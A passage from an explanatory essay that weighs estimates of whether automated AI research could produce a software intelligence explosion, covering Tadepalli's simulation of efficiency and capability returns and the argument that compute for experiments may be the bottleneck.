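The first number means efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, and the second means staff grows 2.4-fold a year. If staff grows at its historical rate, an explosion therefore requires efficiency to rise more than about 2.4-fold a year, and plausible estimates for software gains range from 1.5-fold to ninefold.

Tadepalli calculated capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold, from METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths. These imply that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This figure is less reliable than it looks, because only 15 of the tasks behind it took people more than four hours.

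Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input's value at random from a range. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In 37%, only the efficiency condition failed. In 7%, only the capability condition failed, and in another 7%, both failed. In 95% of the draws, the efficiency returns fell between 0.45 and 2.52, and the capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22.

The 49% is the share of draws that produced an explosion, not the probability of one. Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published estimates, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The inputs also come from years when laboratories were adding chips. Leaving out experiments makes the model overstate the chance of an explosion, and leaving out AI with better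 research judgment than any person makes it understate that chance.

Even if the central estimate is right, progress would accelerate slowly. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of efficiency takes about 96% as long as the last. After ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, the time per doubling would have fallen by only about a third. The model is more useful for identifying the deciding factor. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws, so a software explosion on fixed chips depends more on how quickly the compute needed to run AI falls than on how quickly AI learns new tasks.

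### Experiments also need chips

An AI researcher has to test a new training method on chips, which thinking alone can't supply. If chips limit the number of useful experiments, millions of additional researchers would mostly wait for results.

Tadepalli's result depends on leaving the growth of computing for experiments out of the research input. If that growth is counted alongside the growth of staff, the total input grew by 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. The efficiency returns then fall from 1.07 to 0.80, and the condition for an explosion is no longer met.

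*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives two conflicting estimates of how far research staff can replace computing power. Both are based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing between 2014 and 2024, as salaries rose relative to the price of computing. Under the higher estimate, which counts all research computing, a software explosion is plausible. Under the lower one, which counts only experiments at the scale of the largest models, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

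The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also attributes the experts' disagreement to flawed data and models.

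Eth and Davidson give several reasons why the need to run experiments might not stop progress. Better algorithms let researchers repeat an old experiment with less computing power. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also check designs for mistakes before running them and stop each experiment as soon as the result was clear.

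These replies work best for ideas that researchers can test on small models. If a method's value is visible only in the largest training runs, better algorithms help less, because companies normally use the gains to make those runs more ambitious. Training time is a smaller obstacle. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a laboratory can use a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model.

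A fixed stock of chips would probably allow rapid progress in small models and the software that runs models, where experiments need little computing power, before it allowed a general explosion in AI progress. Those early gains would mostly add AI workers with the abilities of existing models. For transformative growth, research would also have to produce models that take over tasks people still do, and some of that work would stay slow. AI could design a new drug in an afternoon, but trials in patients would still take months or years to show whether it works.
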